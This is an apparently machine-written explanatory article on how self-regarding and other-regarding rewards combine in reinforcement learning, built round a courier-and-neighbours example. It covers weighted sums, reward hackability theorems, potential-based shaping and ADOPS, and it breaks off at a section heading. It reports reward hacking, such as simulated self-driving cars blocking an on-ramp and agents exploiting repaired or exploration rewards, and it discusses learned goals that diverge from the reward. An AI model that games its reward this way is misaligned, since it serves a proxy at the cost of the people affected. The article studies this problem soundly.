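# Combining self-regarding and other-regarding rewards: when an agent's objectives agree, when they conflict, and what design can do

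## What a combined reward is and what it means for its parts to agree

A combined reward is a single score that trains a learning agent on both how well it does its own task and how others fare as a result. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers use a combined reward because a reward for the task alone leaves out the task's effects on others. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, while others wait to use it. Keeping the tool doesn't lower the agent's reward, which does not depend on whether the others finish their work. The obvious fix is to add a second term to the reward for the others' welfare.

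Adding a term to the reward is a common repair. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed several dozen papers, all published before January 2024, on getting ethical behaviour out of reinforcement learners. Most of the researchers changed either the reward or the agent's rule for acting, and training on several objectives at once was one of the two most common approaches. Whether the added term does what its designer hoped depends on how it interacts with the original term.

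### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent acts in an environment in a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a number called a *reward*. For a courier, the state might be the corner it has reached and the parcels it still carries. The action is the next turn, and the reward might be a few points per delivery minus a little for every minute on the road. Researchers call this setting a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

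A *policy* is a rule for choosing which action, or mix of actions, the agent takes in each state. At first the agent doesn't know how the environment works or which outcomes carry reward, so it has to try different actions. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy. Many algorithms do this by making an action more likely when it was followed by more reward than expected.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. A γ close to 1 gives weight to the distant future, and a small γ makes the agent short-sighted. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can bring different returns on different runs, and researchers therefore compare policies by their expected return, the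 average over all the ways things could go:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. With a single reward, J ranks all policies from worst to best, with ties allowed.

### Two rewards and one number

A combined reward has two parts. The *self-regarding reward* depends on the agent's own task or payoff, and the *other-regarding reward* depends on how others fare or how the agent treats them. These names describe what each part measures and imply nothing about motive. A self-regarding reward can produce considerate behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward, and an other-regarding reward can be a poor measure of anyone's welfare.

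If the designer keeps the parts separate, the reward at each step is a vector, a list with one entry per objective, and each policy has a matching list of returns. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that one policy can have a higher return on the first objective and a lower return on the second, in which case neither is better until someone decides how to weigh the objectives against each other. To restore a full ranking of policies, the designer needs a function that turns each list into one number.

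The simplest such function is the *weighted sum*:

combined reward = self-regarding reward + w × other-regarding reward

The weight w, zero or more, fixes how many units of the agent's own reward one unit of the others' is worth. The form has a convenient property. A return is itself a sum, so adding the two rewards at every step, with the same w throughout, gives the same total as adding the two returns at the end:

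J(combined) = J(self) + w × J(other)

An ordinary single-reward learner can therefore train on the combined reward with no change to its algorithm. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the attraction of the weighted sum, but warns that the sum may fail to capture the behaviour the designer intended. Nonlinear rules do not allow this. If a designer wants the neighbours' welfare to count only up to some satisfactory level, for example, that limit applies to the total over all steps, and applying it at each step gives a different result.

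The same weight appears under several names. Hayes and colleagues use positive weights that sum to 1, which is equivalent to dividing the formula above by 1 + w. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use two "caring coefficients", one for the acting agent and one for everybody else. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives the original self-centred reward, and setting the agent's own coefficient to 0 makes it ignore its own reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a single coefficient on other agents' outcomes, which is positive for altruism, zero for selfishness and negative for hostility. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds a social term to each agent's own reward. One version of that term sets the weighting with an angle, where 0 degrees is purely self-regarding and 45 degrees weights the agent's own outcome and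 the others' equally.

The weight w has meaning only relative to the units of the two rewards. If the designer doubles every figure for the neighbours' welfare, the designer must also halve w to keep the agent's behaviour the same. This is awkward for moral objectives, which typically have no common scale, as Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. Combining the rewards into one number also makes the reasons for a choice hard to recover. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. If the robot used a single number, its owner would learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. If it kept the objectives separate, the owner might learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by half a percentage point, and could then disagree with that trade-off.

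### A courier with three routes

A courier, for example, might have three routes for a delivery to the far side of a neighbourhood: a shortcut through people's gardens, a lane behind their houses, and a detour round the whole block. The figures below are expected discounted returns for a complete trip, and higher is better. The last two columns give the combined return at two weights.

| Route | Own return | Neighbours' return | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 1 |
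|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lane | 7 | 4.5 | 9.25 | 11.5 |
| Detour | 4 | 10 | 9 | 14 |

The shortcut gives the courier the highest return, while the detour is best for the neighbours. As long as the courier must commit to a single route, switching routes can't improve one return without worsening the other, so the routes form a Pareto front. The best route therefore depends on the weight w given to the neighbours' return. The shortcut wins at w = 0.5 and the detour wins at w = 1. They tie at w = 0.6, where both score 10 and the lane scores 9.7. In the convention of Hayes and colleagues, where the weights sum to 1, this tie occurs at a weight of 0.375 on the neighbours.

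Then the town opens a footbridge that is quicker than the shortcut and avoids the houses entirely. It scores (11, 11), so its combined return is 11 + 11w, which is higher than that of any of the three older routes whatever the weight. Even with a weight of zero, when the courier is trained only on its own return, its best route is also the best one for the neighbours, so the two rewards no longer conflict over the best choice.

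The bridge brought this about by changing what the courier could do, without any change to the reward. The two rewards score the old routes exactly as they did before, so swapping the detour for the shortcut still gives the courier 6 more and the neighbours 10 less. If the bridge closes for repairs, the two rewards will conflict as much as they did originally.

### Four things "the goals coincide" can mean

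The claim that the courier's goals and the neighbours' coincide when the bridge is open could be about the whole ranking of policies, the top of the ranking, the designer's choice of weight, or the courier itself after training. One of these versions can be true while another is false, so people who confuse them can end up far more reassured than they should be.

The strongest claim is that the two rewards rank every policy alike. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such rewards equivalent. This would hold if, say, the neighbours' return were always twice the courier's own plus 3. Any change of policy that raised one return would then raise the other, so even a half-trained courier would help its neighbours whenever it improved its own return. The actual courier's two rewards rank the three old routes in exactly opposite orders. The bridge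 ranks first under both rewards but doesn't change the order of the old routes, so the rewards are still a hackable pair, meaning that some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

A *shared optimum* is a weaker form of agreement, in which some policy is best for each objective taken alone. The courier has one only when the map includes the bridge. A shared optimum is useful only if the agent actually finds the best policy, because an agent close to its own optimum can still do very badly for others. If the courier never tries the bridge during training and settles on the shortcut, it gets 10 out of a possible 11 by its own reward, while the neighbours get 0 out of a possible 11, the worst result the map allows.

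This worry is plausible because, as Skalse and colleagues note, reinforcement learners are well known for settling on suboptimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also cautions that two rewards can have the same optimal policies and still lead training to different learned policies.

Sometimes the claim is about the combined reward, which a designer has built so that its best policy is also the best one for others. The courier can meet this condition even without the bridge. At w = 0.7 the detour scores 11, the lane 10.15 and the shortcut 10, so the combined reward favours the detour, which is also the best of the three routes for the neighbours. Any weight above 0.6 gives the same result. But the two parts of the reward still disagree as much as before. The designer has only given the neighbours' part enough weight to outweigh the courier's, and the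 courier gives up 6 units of its own return, the gap between the shortcut and the detour. With the bridge open, the courier gives up nothing, and any weight from zero upwards works. So when a designer says that an agent's objective now matches the public's, it seems fair to ask whether the two parts have come to agree or the weight on others has been raised.

Last, someone may mean that the trained agent in fact pursues both ends, which requires distinguishing a reward from a goal. The designer writes the reward, a formula whose output the learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent. A goal, if the agent acquires one, is whatever its behaviour steers towards, including in situations that training never covered. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it and need not become the thing the agent seeks, so a robot rewarded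 for binning trash may end up seeking binned trash rather than reward. The gap between reward and goal can also be measured, at least in toy settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, then tested them in mazes with pairs of objects that the training reward had never set against each other. The agents still chose consistently. A simple scoring of the objects predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, and a preference for the first target's features persisted after training on the second. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general difficulty that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it.

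We can't tell from the payoffs what the courier pursues, with or without the bridge. A courier that crosses the bridge every morning collects (11, 11) whether it has learned to pursue its own return, the neighbours' return, both, or merely bridges. If the bridge closed, a courier pursuing its own return would take the shortcut, while one pursuing the neighbours' return would take the detour. On the old map, without the bridge, a courier trained at w = 0.7 takes the detour, but it might do so because the detour is better for the neighbours or simply because it has learned to go that way.

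The courier's designer faces three questions that also apply to other agents. When does an agent that scores well on its own reward also do well by others? How much of that agreement can the design of the reward bring about? What should the agent do when its own reward still conflicts with the good of others?

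## When two objectives favour the same behaviour

With the footbridge open, the courier's best route was the same at every weight w. More generally, whenever two rewards share an optimal policy, the choice of positive weights has no effect on which policies are best for the combined reward, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why the weights drop out

Call the two returns J₁ and J₂, and suppose that a policy π* is best for both. Take any positive weights a and b. Then for every policy π,

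a × J₁(π) + b × J₂(π) ≤ a × J₁(π*) + b × J₂(π*)

because neither return can be higher under π than under π*. So π* is a best policy for the weighted sum. Now suppose that π ties with π* on that sum. If π had less of one return, it would have to make up the shortfall with more of the other, which is impossible because π* already has the most there is. A policy that ties must therefore be best for both rewards as well. The best policies of the weighted sum are exactly the shared optima, whatever the values of a and b.

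Conversely, if one policy is best at every positive w, it is also best for the agent's own reward (let w shrink towards zero) and for the others' reward (let w grow without limit). A designer can therefore test for a shared optimum by varying w. If no single policy stays best, the two rewards have no shared optimum.

A lemma and a corollary in an appendix to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* show that if two rewards agree on the order of policies, or on which policies are optimal, any combination of them with non-negative weights preserves that agreement. Another lemma there shows that the rewards for which a given policy is optimal form a cone. Adding two of these rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another reward for which the policy is optimal.

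A weight of exactly zero is a special case. Suppose the town builds a second bridge that is as quick as the first but disturbs the neighbours by running under their bedroom windows, so it scores (11, 3). At w = 0 the courier has no reason to prefer either bridge. Any positive weight makes the first bridge the better choice, but at w = 0.01 it leads by only 0.08, which a learner working from noisy experience could easily miss.

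### What a shared optimum leaves open

The weights make no difference only if the agent finds the behaviour that is best for both objectives. A designer who ignores this and sets w to 0.1 will get the shortcut whenever the bridge is closed or the courier has never tried it. Setting w to 0.7 does no harm while the bridge is open and produces the detour when it closes.

Occasional closures also affect whether a single policy can be best for both the courier and the neighbours, because a policy covers every state, including mornings when the bridge is shut. Suppose this happens one day in ten. The courier's own return is highest if it takes the shortcut on those days, which gives average returns of 10.9 for the courier and 9.9 for the neighbours. The neighbours do best if it takes the detour, which gives averages of 10.3 for the courier and 10.9 for the neighbours. No policy is therefore best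 for both.

When an agent falls slightly short of its own best return, the loss to others depends on the payoffs. If the bridge is open every day and the courier takes the shortcut on one day in a hundred, the courier loses 0.01 of its own return and the neighbours lose 0.11. No other route harms the neighbours as much for each unit of return the courier gives up, so a courier within 0.1 of its own best return can reduce theirs by at most 1.1. This guarantee is weak, and it would be weaker if the shortcut were almost as quick as the bridge.

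A shared optimum is also easy to construct if the designer already knows the best policy for the neighbours. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy is optimal for a reward that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for every other action, so the designer could write that reward for the neighbours' best policy. But it would penalise every departure from the policy equally, whether the courier trampled a flowerbed or stopped to let someone pass.

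### Rewards that never pull apart

A stronger kind of agreement has to cover changes of policy anywhere in the ranking. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the set contains no such policies, the rewards are unhackable. Their paper is about a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it, but the definition is symmetric between the two, so it applies equally well to a self-regarding and an other-regarding reward.

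Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, even if their step-by-step values are quite different, as they can be after potential-based shaping. A *trivial* reward, one that gives every policy the same return, is unhackable with respect to any other reward because it never ranks one policy above another. A designer would like something in between, where the two rewards measure different things and one sometimes ties policies that the other does not, but they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

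Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives eight fixed cleaning plans. Each room has a value to the household and a reward for the robot, and both add up over the rooms cleaned. The figures below are in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| Value to the household | Robot's reward | Hackable over the eight plans? | Plans ranked in opposite orders |
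|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the top row the robot gets no reward for the kitchen, and this does no harm. Any plan that gives the robot a higher reward includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which is worth at least as much to the household as the kitchen it may leave dirty. In the next row the robot gets a reward for the attic only. Cleaning the attic alone gives the robot 1 and the household 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gives the robot 0 and the household 2. The last two rows show that giving the same reward for every room, regardless of its value, is safe until the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom put together.

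Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any one thing left in. This rule of thumb can fail. Suppose cleaning the attic is worth 3 to the household, the bedroom 4 and the kitchen 2, and the robot's reward is correct except that it omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth the least, yet the robot scores higher for cleaning the bedroom alone (4) than for cleaning the attic and kitchen (3), while the household values the bedroom at 4 and the other two rooms at 5. The only exact test Skalse and colleagues found was to compare every pair of sets of rooms.

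### Why randomising agents almost always face a conflict

The case in the top row is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can act at random, the two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, a robot that cleans the attic on a random half of days and otherwise does nothing earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the household. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns an average reward of 0 but is worth 1.

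Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomising ones, then they are equivalent.

The reason lies in how a return adds up. For each state and action, count how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. Skalse and colleagues call these figures visit counts. The return is the reward for each state and action multiplied by its visit count, then summed:

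J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the number of times that happens under the policy π. The policy determines these counts, and the reward function determines how much each visit adds to the total. Two reward functions can therefore give different totals for the same set of visits.

We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Since the return is linear in these counts, all the points with the same return under one reward lie on a flat sheet, with higher returns on one side and lower returns on the other. The second reward has its own sheets. If the two sheets through a point cross at an angle, a small step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, so the rewards conflict. They can avoid this only if the sheets coincide and both returns rise on the same side. The rewards then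 rank nearby policies identically and, because the returns are linear, rank all other policies identically too.

The argument works only if that small step can be taken in any direction. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can, as long as the policy gives every action some chance, which is why randomising matters. This needs proof because mixing action probabilities is not the same as mixing visit counts. For example, an agent in a hallway that flips a coin once, to decide whether to walk left or right, ends up in very different places from one that flips a coin at every step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without using linearity, by comparing the directions in which each return rises fastest as the policy changes. The same method covers a different kind of conflict, in which an agent has the right reward but plans with an inaccurate model of its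 environment.

Conflicts also arise among good policies that a competent learner might settle on. The theorem applies to the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return, however small, and to the set of policies that pick one action almost all the time in each state. For example, suppose the bridge is open every day and the courier skips it one day in ten. If it takes the shortcut on those days, the returns average (10.9, 9.9), and if it takes the detour, they average (10.3, 10.9). Both policies are within 1 of the courier's best possible return, but the two rewards still rank them in opposite orders.

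Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to narrow tasks, such as washing dishes or delivering parcels. The reward for such a task and a reward for people's wider interests form a hackable pair unless they rank all policies identically, which they will not. A designer therefore cannot trust that getting better at the task will never go against those interests. Safety has to come from something else, such as limits on what the agent can do or on how far training optimises the reward.

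### Choosing from a short list

The situation is better if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues proved Theorem 2 for this case, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has since corrected it. In the corrected version, for any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on a single line, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to the first and not equivalent to it.

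We can see why by gradually changing the original reward into its exact opposite, which reverses every strict ranking of policies. Each ranking has to pass through a tie before it reverses. At the first tie, at least two policies that the original reward ranked differently are now equal, but no ranking has reversed yet.

The 2022 version required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, which is not enough. Suppose the courier can choose only between the shortcut and the detour. If a second reward ranks them in the same order as the original, the two rewards are equivalent. If it ranks them in the opposite order, the pair is hackable, and if it ties them, the second reward is trivial. The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, because every comparison between them depends only on which direction along the line is better. *Imperfect World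 Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor, and it rarely matters in practice.

The theorem is of limited use to a designer who already has two particular rewards. It shows that some compatible partner exists for the courier's own reward, but the neighbours' reward is not that partner, because it ranks the three old routes in exactly the reverse order. If the list of policies is short, the designer can check every pair directly, as with the robot's rooms.

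### Is the standard too strict?

If nearly every pair of rewards is hackable, the label doesn't help much in telling dangerous pairs from harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a conflict between any two policies, even if no learner would ever move from one to the other. For example, a dishwashing robot has, in principle, some policy that earns nothing for dishes but solves climate change, and this is enough to make its reward hackable. The conflict is harmless in practice because the robot would never have found that policy, so it doesn't give the policy up by getting better at dishes.

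Designers cannot use the same reasoning to dismiss every behaviour that scores badly on the agent's reward but well for others. Simple behaviours of this kind can appear early in training, so designers may come to trust the reward because things are going well, then see others fare worse as the agent improves. How often this happens is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built faulty rewards by hand for nine settings and found that training on them led to reward hacking in five.

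An obvious way to relax the standard is to ignore small conflicts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for agents that plan with an inaccurate model. It counts a conflict only if the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders by more than a tolerance ε each. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such conflict can occur as long as

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

where δ is the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that count. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the agent can safely look up to about 10 steps ahead.

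Part of the proof also applies to two rewards. If they never differ by more than d on a single step, the two returns of any policy differ by at most d/(1 − γ). For the rewards to rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, the gap between one policy's two returns plus the same gap for the other policy must exceed 2ε. This is impossible if ε is at least d/(1 − γ). With d = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the rewards cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than 0.5 each. This bound is useful when one reward closely copies the other, but it is little help with the courier, whose two returns differ by 10 on the shortcut.

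### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes a different definition of reward hacking, based on correlation and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving used as a baseline. Two rewards meet this kind of standard if they tend to be high together in the situations the reference policy brings about, even if they conflict elsewhere.

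The visit counts show what a correlation can guarantee. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy, and let r be the correlation between them, with r above 0. The self-regarding reward then splits into r times the other-regarding reward plus a remainder, which is uncorrelated with the other-regarding reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A new policy can raise the agent's average reward by way of the others' welfare or by way of the remainder. What it gains from the remainder is at most √(1 − r²) × D, by a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), where D measures how far the new policy's pattern of visits has moved from the reference policy's. It follows that

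others' gain ≥ (own gain − √(1 − r²) × D) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. If the agent's own gain is larger than the remainder could account for, others must have gained too.

Suppose that last year's courier took the lane on 45 per cent of days, the bridge on 45 per cent and the shortcut on 10 per cent. Under this reference policy, the two returns have a correlation of about 0.69. If a new courier always takes the bridge, D is about 1.1, the courier gains 0.99 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees that the neighbours gain at least 1 unit. They actually gain 4. If the new courier always takes the shortcut, its own return also improves on last year's, but D is 3, so the formula guarantees nothing, and the neighbours lose everything they had.

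The guarantee is therefore strongest for policies that stay close to the reference policy, and it does not cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The correlation also depends on the choice of reference policy. If last year's courier had taken all four routes equally often, the correlation between the same two returns would have been about −0.24.

### Comparing only two policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, require the two rewards to agree about only two policies. They start with a faulty reward written by a person, train a policy on it, and ask people to compare the policy's runs with those of a reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction, add it to the reward, and repeat the process with the corrected reward.

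They prove that if the best policy for the corrected reward stays the same from one round to the next, that policy does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that people judge each run by its regret, the return the agent gave up through its choices. Under the corrected reward, the best policy has no regret, so none of its runs can rank below a run of the reference policy. The corrected reward has to match every human comparison, so people can't have ranked any of those runs lower either.

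The corrected reward and the true reward are therefore unhackable relative to just these two policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show that the two rewards also meet the standard of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan relative to the same baseline. This guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the reference policy, so the guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. It also depends on the demanding assumptions that people make no mistakes and that they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the assumption about regret strong for their experiments, which used full-length runs.

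In those experiments they simulated the human answers from the true reward, with some noise, in four tasks. In one, rewarding the average speed of traffic had led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody else could merge. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks, which is more than the proof guarantees. But when they kept training on the repaired reward in a task about giving insulin to patients with diabetes, the results eventually got worse, so that reward still had faults that an agent could exploit with more training.

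## Shaping rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added a correction to a reward to change the agent's best policy. Designers also add rewards to help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best, a technique called reward shaping. An agent that earns nothing until the end of a long task may take a long time to learn anything, so the designer adds small rewards along the way as hints. If R is the original reward and F is the added one, the agent trains on R + F.

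The hints can backfire. Suppose the courier gets a point whenever it moves one corner closer to the customer. It can then walk back and forth between two corners, collecting a point on every second step, and if those points add up to more than the reward for delivery, it will never deliver the parcel. The mistake is that the courier loses no points for moving away.

### How the added rewards cancel

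Potential-based shaping fixes this by charging for moves in the wrong direction. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and at each step the agent receives the discounted change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the state it enters.

For example, suppose a trip has three states: the depot, either the lane or somebody's garden, and the customer's door. A designer who wants to spare the neighbours gives the lane a potential of 5 and the garden −3. The depot has a potential of 2, the door has 0 because the trip ends there, and γ is 0.9.

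| Route | Added reward, first step | Added reward, second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 2.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −2 |
| Garden | 0.9 × (−3) − 2 = −4.7 | 0.9 × 0 + 3 = 3 | −4.7 + 0.9 × 3 = −2 |

In the first step, the courier gets −4.7 for entering the garden and 2.5 for entering the lane, which seems to be what the designer wanted, but the second step cancels this difference exactly. The lane's potential adds 0.9 × 5 when the courier enters and, after discounting, subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Only the negative of the depot's potential remains, and it is the same on every route because the courier always starts at the depot.

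The same cancellation happens on a path of any length. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that over T steps the added rewards sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. The agent's policy has no influence on s₀. The other term shrinks to nothing if the task goes on forever, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

If the task ends, the designer has to choose the final potential more carefully. Suppose the state at the door also records whether the neighbours are annoyed, and the designer sets its potential to 10 if they are contented and 0 if they are annoyed. The lane then gives the courier 8.1 more than the garden (0.81 × 10). This could well change the courier's best route, but only because the final potential now acts as an ordinary reward for keeping the neighbours contented.

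### What the 1999 theorem guarantees

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based reward F to a reward R leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever R and the environment's transition rules are. They also proved that if F is not potential-based, adding it changes the optimal policies for some R and some transition rules.

A designer therefore needs the potential-based form only when they know nothing about the transition rules. If they know the map, they may find other terms that leave the best route unchanged. For example, when the footbridge is open every day, adding the neighbours' reward at any positive weight keeps the bridge as the courier's best route, even though that reward is not potential-based.

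Knowing only part of how an environment works often doesn't give a designer any more safe ways to shape rewards. For example, a designer may know that a robot moves only between neighbouring squares of a grid, but not where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, with bounded potentials, is still the only safe form in such cases. Their result applies if, whenever a state could lead to either of two others, one action could lead to the first and a different action to the second, so the agent might be able to choose between them.

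Proposition 16 of Jenner and colleagues shows how much the guarantee involves. Suppose that each of the following has to hold for every R and every environment that fits what the designer knows. Then the four conditions are equivalent:

- Adding F leaves the order of all policies unchanged.
- Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.
- Every policy is optimal if F is the only reward.
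- In every state the agent can reach, all available actions are equally good if F is the only reward.

The main step in the proof is to set R to zero. Every policy is then optimal, so if F never changes the set of optimal policies, every policy must also be optimal under F alone. All policies therefore have the same return c under F. Adding F to any other reward adds c to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged.

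F is what Skalse and colleagues call a trivial reward. This is a problem for a designer who wants to use F as an other-regarding reward, because F gives the same return for trampling gardens as for sparing them, and so does not measure the neighbours' welfare.

### Many versions of one objective

Potential-based shaping never changes the order of policies, so a designer can shape several copies of a reward differently and they will all still rank policies the same way. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping*, used this to turn a single objective into several. They gave each copy of the original reward its own potential-based term, based on a different hint about the task, and had the learner treat the copies as separate objectives.

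These objectives cannot conflict, because each shaping term shifts every policy's return by the same constant and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The Pareto front is therefore a single point, which every optimal policy reaches. The objectives differ only in how they guide the agent while it learns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) reports that the researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, but criticizes the theory for not making clear how to split a problem into objectives. The designer still has to think of useful hints.

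*Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows what the extra copies can add. It uses a standard test in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope to gather speed. The car loses a point for every time step, so a score of −200 means it took 200 steps.

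One shaping term encouraged the car to move right, towards the goal, and another encouraged it to climb. Several learners trained in parallel on the same randomly chosen actions, and the shaped learners then voted on the car's actions. The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes each.

| Learner | Whole run | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −336.3 | −784.7 | −185.1 |
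| Move right | −310.4 | −378.5 | −290.3 |
| Climb | −283.2 | −594.2 | −182.3 |
| Vote of the two shaped learners | −211.2 | −330.6 | −180.2 |

The vote did best over the whole run. Early on, when the hint to move right was most useful, it matched the learner that moved right. Later, when moving right had become a hindrance, it matched the learner that climbed. In *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, Brys (2014) combined objectives differently. The learner estimated the value of each action separately for each objective and acted on the estimates it was most confident in. This brought significant improvements in two problem domains.

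None of this helps with the courier and its neighbours, because the agreement comes from copying a single reward. If the designer shapes both the courier's reward and the neighbours' reward, each return shifts by an amount that is the same for every policy, so the Pareto front moves but contains the same policies as before.

### Action-dependent shaping

Potential-based shaping excludes some harmless rewards. For example, giving an agent its task reward twice doubles every return and leaves the best policies unchanged, but the added reward is not potential-based, because its total depends on what the agent does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that earlier methods were too restrictive. Its method, ADOPS, accepts any added reward and adjusts it only where it would change which actions are best.

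ADOPS compares each action's value for the task with its value with the added reward. If an action is worse for the task but the added reward would make it the best choice, ADOPS lowers the added reward until the action is slightly worse. If an action is among the best for the task but the added reward would put it behind the others, ADOPS raises the added reward until they tie.

We can apply the ideal version of this rule to the courier's three old routes, with the neighbours' return as the added reward. The shortcut, lane and detour are worth 10, 7 and 4 to the courier and bring bonuses of 0, 4.5 and 10. ADOPS cuts the lane's bonus to just under 3 and the detour's to just under 6. Both routes then score just under 10, so the courier still takes the shortcut through the gardens, and the neighbours' return has no effect on its choice.

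This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because the theorem concerns a fixed term that has to be safe for every task and environment, while ADOPS calculates its adjustment for one task. In practice, ADOPS relies on the agent's estimates of how much task reward and added reward will follow each action. The proof for this practical version assumes that training never settles on a policy that the agent could reliably improve by changing its action in a single state.

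Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. They used random network distillation, which gives the agent an added reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Such rewards help an agent explore but can distract it from the task. In a well-known example, an agent stays in front of a television showing random noise because the picture is always new.

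The older methods did badly here. One lets the agent collect exploration rewards throughout an episode, then subtracts their total at the end, scaled up to offset discounting. With episodes of up to 4,500 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the scaling factor can reach about 10¹⁹. The agent learned to stand still and never scored a point, though the researchers ran each version of this method only once. A second method, which subtracts each exploration reward after a short delay, did significantly worse than the exploration reward alone. A third gradually reduces the exploration reward to zero by the middle of training. Its scores started well but dropped as the reward shrank, and never recovered.

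All three versions of ADOPS beat these methods. The version that phased in its adjustments gradually also beat the unmodified exploration reward, with a p-value of 0.038 over 20 runs of each. This evidence is modest, since it comes from one game and the researchers compared several versions, but it suggests that the wider class of rewards has some practical use.

### The dilemma for other-regarding rewards

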